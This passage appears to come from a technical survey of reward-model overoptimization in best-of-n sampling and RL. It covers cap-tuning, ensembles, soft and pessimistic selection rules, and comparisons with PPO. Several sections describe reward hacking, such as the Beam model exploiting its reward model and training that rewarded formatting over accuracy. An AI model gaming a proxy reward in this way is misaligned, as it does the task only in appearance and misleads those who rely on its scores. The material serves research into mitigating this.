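Khalaf and colleagues find the best n by solving an equation. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, takes the proxy and true scores of a set of answers and needs no access to the language model itself. For best-of-n it has five steps:

1. Replace each proxy score with its quantile u.
2. Treat n as a continuous number, and write down how fast the expected true score changes with n. This slope is proportional to ∫₀¹ Q(u) · (1 + n log u) · uⁿ⁻¹ du, where Q is the rank calibration curve.
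3. Estimate the integral with a sum over the labelled answers.
4. Search for the n at which the slope is zero, for example by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it.
5. Round to the nearest whole number.

The factor 1 + n log u is negative for low quantiles and positive for high ones. At n = 10 it changes sign at about the 90th percentile, so a slightly larger n moves probability from answers below that point to answers above it. The slope is zero when the gain from the answers above cancels the loss from those below. In the earlier example, where the scorer fails in its top one percent, the slope is zero at n = 18.8, which rounds to the true peak of 19.

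Khalaf and colleagues first tried HedgeTune on a made-up example in which the true score is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), so the best answers lie near the 92nd percentile. The average true score of the selected answer is 0.19 at n = 1, peaks at 0.68 at n = 12 and 13, and falls to 0.32 by n = 80. HedgeTune found this peak exactly, and it also located the peaks in their experiment with 60,000 summaries, in which they had reversed the scores at the top of the ranking.

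They then trained small proxy reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons between answers from a 1.4-billion-parameter model. A gold reward model labelled the comparisons, and they either left the labels intact or flipped a quarter of them at random. Each proxy scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Where the true score rose and then fell as n grew, the pattern was more pronounced with noisy labels and less training data. With some proxies the true score fell from the start, so n = 1 was best. With others it fell or stayed flat at first and improved only at larger n.

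The method can fail on that last pattern. If the true score falls and then rises, the slope is zero at the worst n, and an algorithm that only looks for a zero slope will return that n. A curve with several turns has several points where the slope is zero. HedgeTune also doesn't test its choice on fresh prompts.

For plain best-of-n, the pool method avoids the first two problems because the same labelled answers give the whole curve up to the pool size, which makes the peak easy to find. Solving for a zero slope is more useful when a selection rule has a continuous setting, such as the temperature in soft best-of-n, although Khalaf and colleagues found this numerically unstable in the made-up example.

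Either method needs true scores, and Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them from a language-model judge or from a reward model that takes too much compute for everyday use. A cap chosen this way protects only against errors that that judge or model doesn't share.

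## Changing the scorer or the selection rule

The alternative to capping n is to change either the scorer, by combining several reward models into a better score, or the highest-score rule, by choosing less greedily among the scored answers. Most of these methods have a setting that controls how strongly they select, so they need true scores for tuning, just as a cap does.

### Scoring with an ensemble

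An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same answers. It protects against errors that some members make and others don't. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to turn the members' scores into one:

- Mean scoring takes the average.
- Worst-case scoring takes the lowest score.
- Variance-penalized scoring takes the average minus c times the variance of the members' scores, where c sets the size of the penalty.

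Best-of-n then returns the answer with the highest combined score. In this invented example, five reward models score three answers, and c is 0.5.

| Answer | Members' scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, a good answer | 1.4, 1.5, 1.6, 1.7, 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.59 |
| B, which one member overrates | 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 4.4 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.95 |
| C, which all members overrate | 2.4, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.6 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.50 |

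Mean scoring ranks B above A because one member's mistake is large enough to raise the average, while the other two rules rank A above B. All three rules pick C because the members agree on it.

Worst-case scoring also requires the ensemble's reward models to use the same scale. Preference training determines only the differences between a model's scores, so one model's scores may all be two points lower than the others'. The lowest score then nearly always comes from that model, and the ensemble works like a single reward model. Subtracting each model's average score on the prompt from its individual scores removes the offset.

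Coste and colleagues tested the three rules by repeating the gold-reward-model experiment of Gao and colleagues with open models. A policy with 1.4 billion parameters wrote the answers, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences supplied the true scores. The proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters. Each ensemble had five members trained on the same data with different random seeds, which changed only the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the training examples. In some runs, they flipped 25 percent of the preference labels to imitate disagreement among human labelers.

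They ran best-of-n up to n = 12,500. With the 44-million-parameter proxies and clean labels, the ensembles' final true scores were up to about 30 percent higher than the average for single reward models. With noisy labels, the improvement reached about 75 percent (70 in the abstract). Mean scoring still overoptimized when the labels were noisy, while the other two rules showed no decline at any n tested. Adding a fourth member to the ensemble helped noticeably, but a fifth added little.

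These percentages compare the methods at n = 12,500, where an overoptimized single model has already lost part of its gain. The advantage over a single model with a well-chosen cap would be smaller. Random label errors are also a fairly mild test because they don't push every member towards the same mistake, the way a shared taste among labelers for long or confident answers would. A five-member ensemble requires training five models and scoring every answer five times, but generating the answers takes no more compute than before.

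Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) were more cautious in *Helping or Herding?*. For both sample selection and reinforcement learning, they compared ensembles whose members differed only in their fine-tuning seed with ensembles whose members were also pretrained separately. Reward models that performed about equally well on ordinary data gave very different scores to optimized answers, and an ensemble can use that disagreement. Both kinds of ensemble beat single reward models, and separate pretraining helped more. But some exploits survived because every member made the same mistake, such as overrating answers written as lists.

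The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because the experiment by Coste and colleagues, like the original one by Gao and colleagues, couldn't detect biases that the proxies shared with the gold reward model.

Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, give a formula for how much shared errors limit an ensemble. Suppose m scorers each compare a right answer with a wrong one. Each scorer's margin in favour of the right answer is normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation σ, and any two scorers' margins have correlation η. Their combined score then picks the right answer with probability

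Φ( √( m / (σ²·(1 + η(m − 1))) ) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The table gives the results for σ = 1.

| Correlation η | 1 scorer | 5 scorers | Unlimited scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 99% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 90% | 92% |
| 0.9 | 84% | 85% | 85% |

If scorers have a correlation of 0.5, combining any number of them helps no more than combining two independent ones. Adding one scorer with different training data or a different base model can therefore help more than adding many copies of the same one.

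### Fitting weights to several scorers

Equal weights waste a good scorer when the others are poor. Wang and colleagues instead fit the weights to labelled answers. Their scorers can be reward models or language models, with a language model's score being the log-probability it gives the answer. The method has three steps:

1. Draw answers to a few hundred prompts, and collect their true scores and every scorer's score.
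2. Start with all weights at 1, and adjust them by gradient ascent to raise the average true score of the selected answers. A penalty can keep the weights from growing too large.
3. On new prompts, return the answer with the highest weighted score, or sample answers with probabilities that increase with that score.

A scorer's fitted weight can be negative. One test on multiple-choice science questions with pictures used a synthetic scorer whose accuracy the experimenters could set. When the scorer was right less than about 40 percent of the time, roughly the rate of guessing, fitting gave it a negative weight. The system then treated the scorer's preference for an answer as evidence against that answer, and still benefited from using the scorer.

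A second test used four small language models on GSM8K. Each model in turn wrote up to 200 answers per problem, and all four scored them by average log-probability per token. Wang and colleagues fitted the weights on 200 problems and tested them on the other 1,119. The table gives accuracy averaged over values of n from 20 to 200. The middle column shows the best result from any one model's score or the plain sum of all four.

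| Model writing the answers | Single answer | Best simple score | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 59.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 63.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 75.5% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.5% | 84.3% |

Fitting helped the three weaker models by 1.4 to 3.4 points but made no difference for Phi-3.5, the strongest. When Gemma or Qwen2 wrote the answers, Phi-3.5 received by far the largest weight as a scorer, so fitting mostly served to select which scorer to rely on. Neither test used trained reward models, so the tests don't show how well the method handles the biases that such models share.

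A version that needs less computation calculates the weights from the averages and covariances of the scores. It was competitive for three of the four models. When Gemma generated the answers, it reached only 43.4 percent, no better than a single sample, apparently because the scorers' errors were too closely correlated for the calculation to be stable.

### Soft best-of-n

The highest-score rule returns the top answer even when its lead is tiny. Soft best-of-n instead returns answer i with probability

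exp(λ·sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(λ·sⱼ),

where sᵢ is its proxy score. With λ = 0, this is a random pick, and as λ grows it approaches plain best-of-n. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), which introduced the method under this name, divides the score by λ instead of multiplying, so its small values of λ are the greedy ones.

The five answers to the shirt question had proxy scores of −0.3, 0.2, 1.6, −0.9 and 2.1. With λ = 1, their exponentials are 0.74, 1.22, 4.95, 0.41 and 8.17, which add up to 15.49. The rule returns draw 5, the long wrong answer, with probability 8.17/15.49, or 53 percent.

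| λ | Returns draw 3 (best answer) | Returns draw 5 (wrong) | Average proxy score | Average true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 0.54 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 32% | 53% | 1.60 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 26% | 71% | 1.92 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 8% | 92% | 2.06 | 1.7 |
| Unlimited | 0% | 100% | 2.10 | 1.0 |

Softening the choice raises the average true score from 1.0 to 4.3. Using a smaller n works better in this example, since plain best-of-2 averages 4.8 over all pairs of these five answers.

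Unlike plain best-of-n, the soft rule depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score has the same effect as doubling λ, so a λ tuned for one reward model may be wrong for another.

The soft rule approximates the tilted distribution, which multiplies the reference policy's probability for each answer by exp(λ·s) and rescales the results to add up to 1. No other distribution has a higher average proxy score at the same KL divergence. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that, for scores between 0 and 1, the KL divergence from the tilted distribution to the soft rule's output is at most

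sinh²(λ/2) / n.

With λ = 5 and n = 1,000, the bound is 0.04 nats. With λ = 10, it is 5.5 nats, which is too large to be useful. The bound grows because strong tilting relies on answers that 1,000 draws may not contain.

Aminian and colleagues bound how far the soft rule moves the output from the reference policy. If scores lie between 0 and R, the KL divergence is at most log[ n / (1 + (n − 1)·exp(−λR)) ], which approaches λR as n grows. With λ = 3 and R = 1, the divergence stays below 3 nats for any n, while plain best-of-n reaches 5.91 nats at n = 1,000 and keeps rising. The soft rule also makes no answer more than exp(λR) times as likely as it is under the reference policy, which is about 20 times in this example.

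The soft rule loses this protection when scores have heavy tails and no upper limit. One extreme score then takes nearly all the weight, and the rule behaves like plain best-of-n. Clipping the scores or replacing them with quantiles restores the protection by capping the scores.

Aminian and colleagues had a 1-billion-parameter model answer prompts from a safety test set and used a language-model judge for the true scores. With a weak reward model, quality fell at large n, and the soft rule made the drop smaller. In their theory, plain best-of-n is the better choice when the scorer is accurate. Khalaf and colleagues found that a well-chosen λ reached the peak true score with several reward models trained on noisy labels. When selecting by the proxy lowered the true score from the start, the best λ was zero. They used true scores to find these values, as their HedgeTune algorithm requires.

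### Best-of-Poisson

Khalaf and colleagues also propose choosing n at random. Best-of-Poisson takes a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds 1 to get n, and runs plain best-of-n. If no scores tie, its KL divergence is

log(μ + 1) − 1 + exp(−μ − 1)·[Ei(μ + 1) − Ei(1)] / μ,

where Ei is the exponential integral, a standard special function. When scores are quantiles, this exceeds the lowest KL possible for the same average score by at most 0.007 nats.

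Best-of-Poisson improves very little on plain best-of-n, which is already close to the optimum. With μ = 9, Best-of-Poisson takes ten draws on average, returns an answer at an average quantile of 0.901, and has a KL of 1.315 nats. Plain best-of-n would need about 1.321 nats to reach the same quantile.

Best-of-Poisson doesn't prevent overoptimization either. In the experiments by Khalaf and colleagues, its true score also rose and then fell. Its practical advantage is that μ can take any positive value, which allows settings between n = 1 and n = 2 when even selection with two draws is too strong. However, the number of draws per prompt is unpredictable.

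### Pessimism about high scores

A reward model is least tested on rare answers, so a very high score for a rare answer deserves some suspicion. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a selection rule and compares its guarantees with those of best-of-n.

Huang and colleagues measure regret, which is the average true score of a better comparison policy minus that of the selection method. Regret depends on ε² and C. ε² is the mean squared difference between proxy and true scores on the reference policy's answers. C is the average factor by which the comparison policy's answers are more likely under that policy than under the reference policy. If the comparison policy gives only correct answers, in their usual proportions, and 10 percent of the reference policy's answers are correct, C is 10. They call C a coverage coefficient, which is different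 from coverage in the pass@n sense.

For scores between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret of best-of-n is at most

C/n + √(n·ε²).

The term C/n reflects the risk that n draws contain nothing good enough, so it shrinks as n grows. The term √(n·ε²) reflects scoring errors. Best-of-n makes any answer at most n times as likely, so the mean squared error on the selected answers can be up to n times that on ordinary ones.

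With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the two terms balance at n = 100, where each is about 0.1. The best guarantee any method can offer is about √(C·ε²), or 0.03. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n can't close this gap in general. For every n, there is a case with small C where best-of-n's regret is on the order of ε^(2/3), whereas the best possible guarantee shrinks faster, in proportion to ε.

Their algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, comes close to the best guarantee:

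1. Draw n answers and score them.
2. Give each answer the weight max(0, (s − t)/β), where s is its proxy score. Choose the threshold t so that the weights average 1.
3. Go through a set of draws and accept each answer with a probability proportional to its weight. Return the first one accepted, or one extra draw if none is.

A larger β makes the rule more cautious. Suppose the model gives only the five answers to the shirt question, each equally often. With β = 0.5, the threshold is 0.6. Draw 3 gets a weight of 1.0/0.5 = 2, draw 5 gets 1.5/0.5 = 3, and the rest get zero. The rule returns the best answer 40 percent of the time and the long wrong one 60 percent of the time, for an average true score of 4.6.

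The weights grow in proportion to the score instead of exponentially, so an answer with an extreme score gains only a modest advantage. The rule maximizes the average proxy score minus β times the χ² divergence, a penalty that depends on the square of how much more likely each answer becomes. With β fixed, the guarantee does not get worse as n grows. In the example above, a regret of about 0.03 would require a β of about 0.003 and roughly 300 draws.

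The measured gains are less clear than the theory. Huang and colleagues compared their rule with best-of-8,192 on three benchmarks, using four reward models. The table shows the percentage increase in GSM8K accuracy over the reference policy, Phi-3-Mini.

| Reward model | Pessimism | Best-of-8,192 |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | 0.9 | −5.6 |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | 5.6 | 4.1 |
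| Llama-RM (3 billion) | 12.0 | 12.1 |
| ArmoRM (8 billion) | 12.4 | 13.1 |

Pessimism did better in 8 of the 12 combinations of benchmark and reward model, but the error ranges overlap everywhere except in the OASST result above. The comparison also favours pessimism, since it used the best β for pessimism but kept n at 8,192 for best-of-n. With a well-chosen n, best-of-n would probably have lost less with the weakest reward model.

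Huang and colleagues suspect that the differences are small because the tasks have right or wrong answers. Their suboptimality proof needs a comparison policy that makes some answers far more likely than others. On right-or-wrong tasks the ideal policy raises all correct answers by the same factor, and best-of-n with a well-tuned n is already close to optimal.

### Why win rate gives a different verdict

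Adam Block, one of the researchers behind that analysis, reconsidered the question with Ved Sriraman in March 2026. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* measures success by win rate against the reference policy, judged by true scores. It defines the scorer's error, e, as the share of answer pairs that the proxy and the true score rank differently.

Up to constants and logarithms, the win-rate regret of best-of-n is at most n·e plus the part of the comparison policy's probability that n draws can't reproduce. Sriraman and Block prove that no method can have a much better guarantee, so best-of-n with a well-tuned n is essentially optimal for win rate. It can still overoptimize when n is too large, because the n·e term grows with n.

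The two analyses reach different conclusions because an average reflects how much better one answer is than another, while a win rate reflects only which is better. Suppose system A always returns an answer worth 1 point, which beats 99 percent of the reference policy's answers. System B returns a rare answer worth 100 points half the time and the worst possible answer, worth 0, otherwise. B has the higher average, 50 points to 1, but A's win rate is 99 percent and B's is about 50 percent. The earlier proof against best-of-n relies on rare answers with unusually high true scores, which hardly affect a win rate.

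When answers are either right or wrong, the two measures agree. If a method is right with probability a and the reference policy is right with probability b, the method's win rate is 1/2 + (a − b)/2.

Win rate is a natural measure for a chat system whose users compare pairs of answers. But it measures rare, serious harm poorly, because a 2 percent chance of a disastrous answer lowers the win rate by at most two percentage points.

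Sriraman and Block also propose a variant that separates the number of draws from the strength of selection. It draws n answers and returns one at random from the top n/M by proxy score. With n = 1,000 and M = 50, it picks among the top 20. As n grows, this becomes the quantilizer with q = 1/M. The scoring-error term in its regret bound is M·e instead of n·e, so with M fixed, extra draws don't make the guarantee worse. M still needs tuning, because too large a value can cause overoptimization. Sriraman and Block expect plain best-of-n to remain the usual choice when there is no need to increase n safely.

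They also show that pessimism's win-rate regret, even with the best β, can be larger than the variant's by an arbitrarily large factor.

### Four rules with the same scorer

The table compares the rules on the earlier example of a scorer that fails in its top one percent. In that example, 40 percent of answers scored below the 90th percentile are correct, compared with 80 percent between the 90th and 99th percentiles and 10 percent above the 99th. The table uses quantiles in place of scores and shows each rule at its best setting. It assumes a very large number of draws for every rule except plain best-of-n.

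| Selection rule | Best setting | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain best-of-n | n = 19 | 62% |
| Soft best-of-n | λ = 19 | 62% |
| Pessimism | Threshold at the 88th percentile | 68% |
| Random choice from the top fraction | Top 10% | 73% |

Soft best-of-n does not improve on plain best-of-n because, on quantiles, the two have almost the same output distribution. Pessimism gives less weight to the very top, and random choice weights the whole top tenth equally, so both return fewer answers from the defective one percent.

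The example strongly favors random choice because the cut-off is exactly where the scorer becomes reliable. Choosing at random from the top 5 percent gives 66 percent accuracy, and from the top 1 percent, 10 percent. If the top 1 percent of answers were always correct, plain best-of-n would approach 100 percent accuracy as n grows, while choosing at random from the top 10 percent would give 82 percent.

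### Adapting the rule to each prompt

One setting of the selection rule may be too cautious for some prompts and too greedy for others. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) adjusts the rule for each prompt according to how the highest proxy scores are distributed. It scales scores to between 0 and 1, and the tail counts as heavy when many answers score close to 1. This differs from the heavy-tailed noise discussed earlier, where a few errors are enormous.

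The method estimates the tail from the K highest of n scores, with K equal to the square root of n. For each of these scores, it divides the distance from 1 to the next score below the top K by the distance from 1 to the score itself, and takes the logarithm. The average of these logarithms is the tail estimate κ. If the three highest scores are 0.99, 0.95 and 0.90 and K = 2, then κ is (log 10 + log 2)/2, or 1.5. The method then sets

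α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀),

where κ₀ is the median estimate over all prompts, and samples answers in proportion to

[1 + (α − 1)·λ·s]^(1/(α − 1)).

When α is close to 1, this is the exponential weight of soft best-of-n. At α = 2, the weight is linear in the score, as in pessimism, but without the threshold. With λ = 10, an answer that scores 1 gets about 148 times the weight of one that scores 0.5 when α is near 1, but only 2.9 times at α = 1.5 and 1.8 times at α = 2.

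Hsu and colleagues tested the method with three language models and four reward models on GSM8K, MATH and parts of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, with n up to 1,024. With plain and soft best-of-n, accuracy typically rose and then fell as n grew. With pessimism, accuracy didn't fall, but it stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails reached higher accuracy than pessimism without a later decline, and the results were similar on a test of human preferences.

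The theoretical case is weaker, because it compares upper bounds on regret, and a method with a higher bound can still perform better. The tail estimate also depends only on proxy scores, which can't show whether the highest-scoring answers are good. In the audit by Gui and colleagues, another label-free measure, the spread of the top scores, did worse than chance at identifying the risky cases. Hsu and colleagues say their estimate can be noisy with fewer than 50 draws and misleading when scores form several clusters. They also say the formula for α is a heuristic.

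### Matching the remedy to the fault

The choice should start from a pool of labelled answers like the one used to set a cap. If separately trained reward models are available, it is worth scoring the pool with those too.

| Finding | What to try |
|---|---|
| Ranking accuracy is near 50 percent | A different reward model, since no selection rule can rescue this one |
| The top-scoring answers are often wrong, and the reward models disagree about them | Worst-case or variance-penalized scoring |
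| The top-scoring answers are often wrong, and the reward models agree on them | A scorer with different training data or a different base model |
| The very top is bad, but the answers just below it are good | A random choice from the top fraction, or pessimism |
| Several scorers differ widely in quality | Weights fitted to a few hundred labelled prompts |
| True quality is still rising at the largest n tested | Plain best-of-n, capped at that n |

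If the number of draws is likely to increase, a rule with a separate limit on selection is safer than plain best-of-n. The simplest such rule is to choose from a fixed top fraction of the draws, because it uses ranks and so doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. Best-of-Tails is worth testing when the best setting clearly varies between prompts and each prompt gets at least 50 draws.

A fair test compares a remedy with plain best-of-n at the n where plain best-of-n performs best, on prompts that neither method was tuned on. A remedy that beats only best-of-8,192 may be no better than drawing fewer answers, which also takes less compute.

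## Comparing best-of-n with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning optimizes the same proxy score by changing the model's weights. The model writes answers, a reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The usual algorithm in this research is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which makes many small updates and limits how far each one moves the model. Which method looks better depends on whether the two are compared at the same KL divergence, proxy score or compute per answer.

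### The gold-score curve under PPO

Gao and colleagues ran PPO as well as best-of-n in their gold-reward-model experiment. With d again standing for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score under PPO followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where α and β take different values from those for best-of-n. The slope of this curve is α − β − β log d. Setting it to zero puts the peak at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gold score is β · exp(α/β − 1).

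The table compares the two formulas using invented constants. Best-of-n has α = 1 and β = 0.25, as in the earlier example, and PPO has α = 0.6 and β = 0.25.

| KL (nats) | n needed for that KL | Gold score, best-of-n | Gold score, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 147 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| 16 | 24 million | 0.00 | 1.01 |
| 100 | 7 × 10⁴³ | – | 0.24 |

The logarithm makes the PPO curve bend much more slowly. In this example, PPO peaks at almost the same height as best-of-n, but at a KL of 16.4 nats, about four times as large.

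The PPO formula can't be right for very small d, because its slope grows without limit as d approaches zero. Gao and colleagues tried replacing log d with log(1 + d), which gives a finite slope at zero, but that version predicted gold scores at larger KL substantially less accurately.

In the fits, α hardly depended on the size of the proxy reward model, while β fell as the proxy grew. The peak depends exponentially on α/β, so a modest drop in β moves it a long way. With α = 0.6, lowering β from 0.3 to 0.2 moves the peak from 7 nats to 55 and raises its height from 0.82 to 1.48.

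### Equal KL and equal proxy score

PPO needed more KL than best-of-n both to improve the gold score and to overoptimize. In *Lecture 9* of his post-training course, Lambert reads the published curves as showing PPO using about ten times as much KL. The best-of-n curves end at about 10 nats, so PPO's would extend to around 100. He also points out that with small reward models, the gold score turned down much more sharply under PPO.

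The methods look far more alike when compared at equal proxy score. PPO started with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores, so it needed a bigger rise in proxy score to match best-of-n's early improvement, but it reached a higher peak gold score. In this experiment, PPO would therefore be the better choice for someone who wants the highest gold score and can stop training at the right moment, while best-of-n would be better for staying close to the reference policy.

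The result comes from one family of models and mostly default PPO settings, and Gao and colleagues warn that other settings might produce different trends.

### Why training moves the model further

Best-of-n reweights answers that the reference policy already gives. Each draw comes from the same unchanged model, so the KL divergence from the reference policy grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each training step starts from a policy that earlier steps have changed. In the PPO runs without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, as one would expect if the steps kept moving the model in a consistent direction.

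The effect of best-of-n selection compounds quickly when it is repeated. If a model learns to imitate its own best-of-4 answers perfectly, its answers fall below quantile u of the original model's score distribution with probability u⁴. The best of four answers from this new model then falls below u with probability (u⁴)⁴, or u¹⁶, which matches best-of-16 from the original model. After eight rounds of such training, the model behaves like best-of-65,536, beyond the largest n that Gao and colleagues tested, although no round drew more than four answers per prompt.

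Perfect imitation would still only reweight the original answers. Real training also generalizes from the answers it rewards, so it can make some outputs far more common than best-of-n could at any feasible n, including outputs that the reference policy almost never gives. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared visual question-answering models before and after training on imperfect rewards. Training left old failures uncorrected and created new ones. On questions about charts, rewarding only the answer's format multiplied the reward by 4.7 but accuracy by only 1.1. Best-of-n with the same reward would also favour well-formatted wrong answers, but it could make them at most n times as likely.

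### Why KL misleads across methods

KL measures every change to the distribution, whether or not it affects quality. Suppose the reference policy opens one answer in 100 with "Certainly", and training makes the model do so every time. If nothing else changes, the answers are no better, but the KL is log 100, or 4.6 nats, which is more than the KL of best-of-64. Now suppose the reference policy answers a question correctly half the time, and training makes it always correct. If nothing else changes, the KL is log 2, or 0.69 nats, less than a sixth as much.

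Gao and colleagues argue more generally that some changes increase KL without affecting either score, while small, targeted changes can alter behaviour substantially. They conclude that KL is useful for comparing runs of one method but should not be used to compare how much different methods optimize.

Answer length also complicates the comparison. A trained model's KL adds up across tokens, so an average of 0.02 nats per token comes to 10 nats over a 500-token answer. The KL formula for best-of-n doesn't include length.

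A low KL doesn't guarantee that a trained model's answers will closely resemble the original model's. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, found that trained models differed greatly in answer length, and that their estimated KL did not reflect these differences.

### A KL penalty as early stopping

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually includes a KL penalty. In the version that Coste and colleagues describe, the reward for an answer is its proxy score minus β times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under the trained model to its probability under the initial model. This β sets the strength of the penalty and is unrelated to the β in the curve above.

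In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given KL. Runs with the penalty followed the same curve of gold score against KL as runs without it, but settled at an earlier point, much like stopping the run early. The penalty did raise the proxy score at a given KL, which widened the gap between proxy and gold scores, so Gao and colleagues left it out of their other PPO runs.

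They add that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings of the training run. By contrast, Lambert writes in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of his textbook, that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL but may take more training steps to reach that KL. The experiment doesn't support his view, but it can't rule it out because it used only one setup.

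Replacing the reward model during training may help more than a penalty. Gao and colleagues calculate the effect of collecting fresh labels and training a new reward model k times, using each model for an equal share of the distance d. If α and β stayed the same and the distances added up, the final gold score would rise by β · d · log k. With the constants in the table and d = 4, going from one reward model to four would raise the gold score from 1.0 to 2.4. The formula's slope is impossibly steep near zero distance, so the calculated gain grows without limit as k increases. The calculation therefore holds only up to some unknown k.

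### The mathematics that links them

The ideal solution to training with a KL penalty is the tilted distribution that soft best-of-n approximates, with λ = 1/β. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch show that best-of-n has the same form with a transformed reward.

Best-of-n multiplies the probability of an answer at quantile u by n · uⁿ⁻¹, which is the same as

n · exp((n − 1) · log u).

So if no answers tie, best-of-n exactly matches the ideal result of training on the reward log u with a penalty of β = 1/(n − 1), which is 1/63 for best-of-64. Since log u rises whenever the proxy score does, it ranks the answers in the same order, but it limits the gain from extreme scores. Moving from the 90th percentile to the very top adds only 0.105 to the reward, however large the raw score becomes, whereas training on raw scores rewards an outlier more the higher it scores.

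Using the quantile u itself as the reward gives the policy with the highest possible win rate, as measured by the proxy, at a given KL. Best-of-n nearly matches this policy. Best-of-2 wins 66.7 percent of the time, compared with 67.6 percent for the ideal policy at the same KL, and Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch find that this is the largest gap at any n. At n = 64 the gap is less than a thousandth of a percentage point.

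Other papers reach a similar conclusion without transforming the reward. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) shows that, under strong assumptions, best-of-n approximates the tilted distribution for raw scores, with β close to the standard deviation of the scores divided by √(2 log n). If scores are normally distributed, a tilt that reaches the same average proxy score as best-of-64 has a KL of about 2.7 nats, compared with 3.2 for best-of-64. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that the two approaches converge for long answers made of independent tokens if n grows exponentially with length. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* extends the analysis to models in which each token depends on earlier ones.

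These theorems describe the best solution to a training objective, and a real PPO run may never reach it. They also don't cover the runs by Gao and colleagues that had no KL penalty. Without a penalty, the best solution is to always return the highest-scoring answer, which corresponds to best-of-n with unlimited n.

### Later experiments with shared scorers

Aouad and colleagues compared best-of-n with an idealized form of reinforcement learning, using the same imperfect proxies for both. Instead of training a model, they weighted each test prompt's 8,192 answers by the exponential weights of soft best-of-n and calculated the weighted average gold score. Under both methods, the peak gold score grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. The table gives the share of variation that this formula explains.

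| Proxy size | Labels | Best-of-n | Exponential weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Clean | 99.2% | 99.1% |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | 95.1% | 94.7% |
| 1.7 billion | Clean | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| 1.7 billion | Noisy | 96.3% | 95.3% |
| 4 billion | Clean | 97.2% | 97.0% |

More preference data therefore helps both methods in nearly the same way, though the figures don't show that the two peaks were equally high. The experiment only reweighted answers from the reference policy, so it leaves out the effects of updating a model's parameters. Aouad and colleagues leave actual policy training to future work.

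Malik and colleagues trained policies using PPO with 17 reward models, starting from Tulu 3 8B SFT, the model that also wrote the answers for their best-of-16 tests. Before PPO, this model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. PPO raised its average to roughly the same level with reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the paper's benchmark. That level was close to the 60.3 of a version trained by direct preference optimization. Once a reward model was good enough, a better one made little difference to PPO.

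Malik and colleagues found that some reward models with top benchmark scores did not help PPO at all. This happened when the reward model was built on a different model from the policy, such as Llama Instruct instead of Tulu, or was trained on prompts unlike those in the PPO run. Best-of-n results still correlated with benchmark scores, so a reward model that works well for selection may be a poor choice for training. The paper reported the best checkpoint from each group of runs, so its scores don't measure how far quality fell when training continued too long.

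One reason for the difference is that best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, while a training step also depends on the differences between them. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every answer correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, but can do worse than a less accurate one in reinforcement learning. If the accurate model gives good and bad answers nearly the same score, best-of-n still picks the best one, but training receives only a weak signal.

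The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this problem in the training of the language model Beam. When the reward model scored answers one at a time, the scores for each prompt filled only about a quarter of the available range. A version based on how strongly the reward model preferred one answer gave nearly the maximum reward for trivial differences. Simple verdicts on pairs of answers worked better. Under the first training recipe, performance peaked early and then collapsed as Beam exploited the reward model. Under the second, it levelled off early. Under the final recipe, which also penalized long answers, scores on separate test comparisons rose throughout training.

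*GRAM-R²* (2025) reports that its reward models behave similarly under PPO and best-of-n, so the two methods don't always give different results. It is safest to test a reward model with the method that will use it.

### Teaching a model to imitate its best-of-n answers

Distillation trains a model to give in one draw what best-of-n would have selected from many. The simplest version, which Lambert calls rejection sampling, fine-tunes the model on the selected answers. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch found that this brought only marginal gains with n = 8, because it needs a lot of data and discards seven of every eight answers.

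Their method, BoNBoN, also uses the worst answer. It adds a second training objective based on how much selection should change the odds between the best and worst answers. On average, the logarithm of those odds should rise by

(n − 1) · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)),

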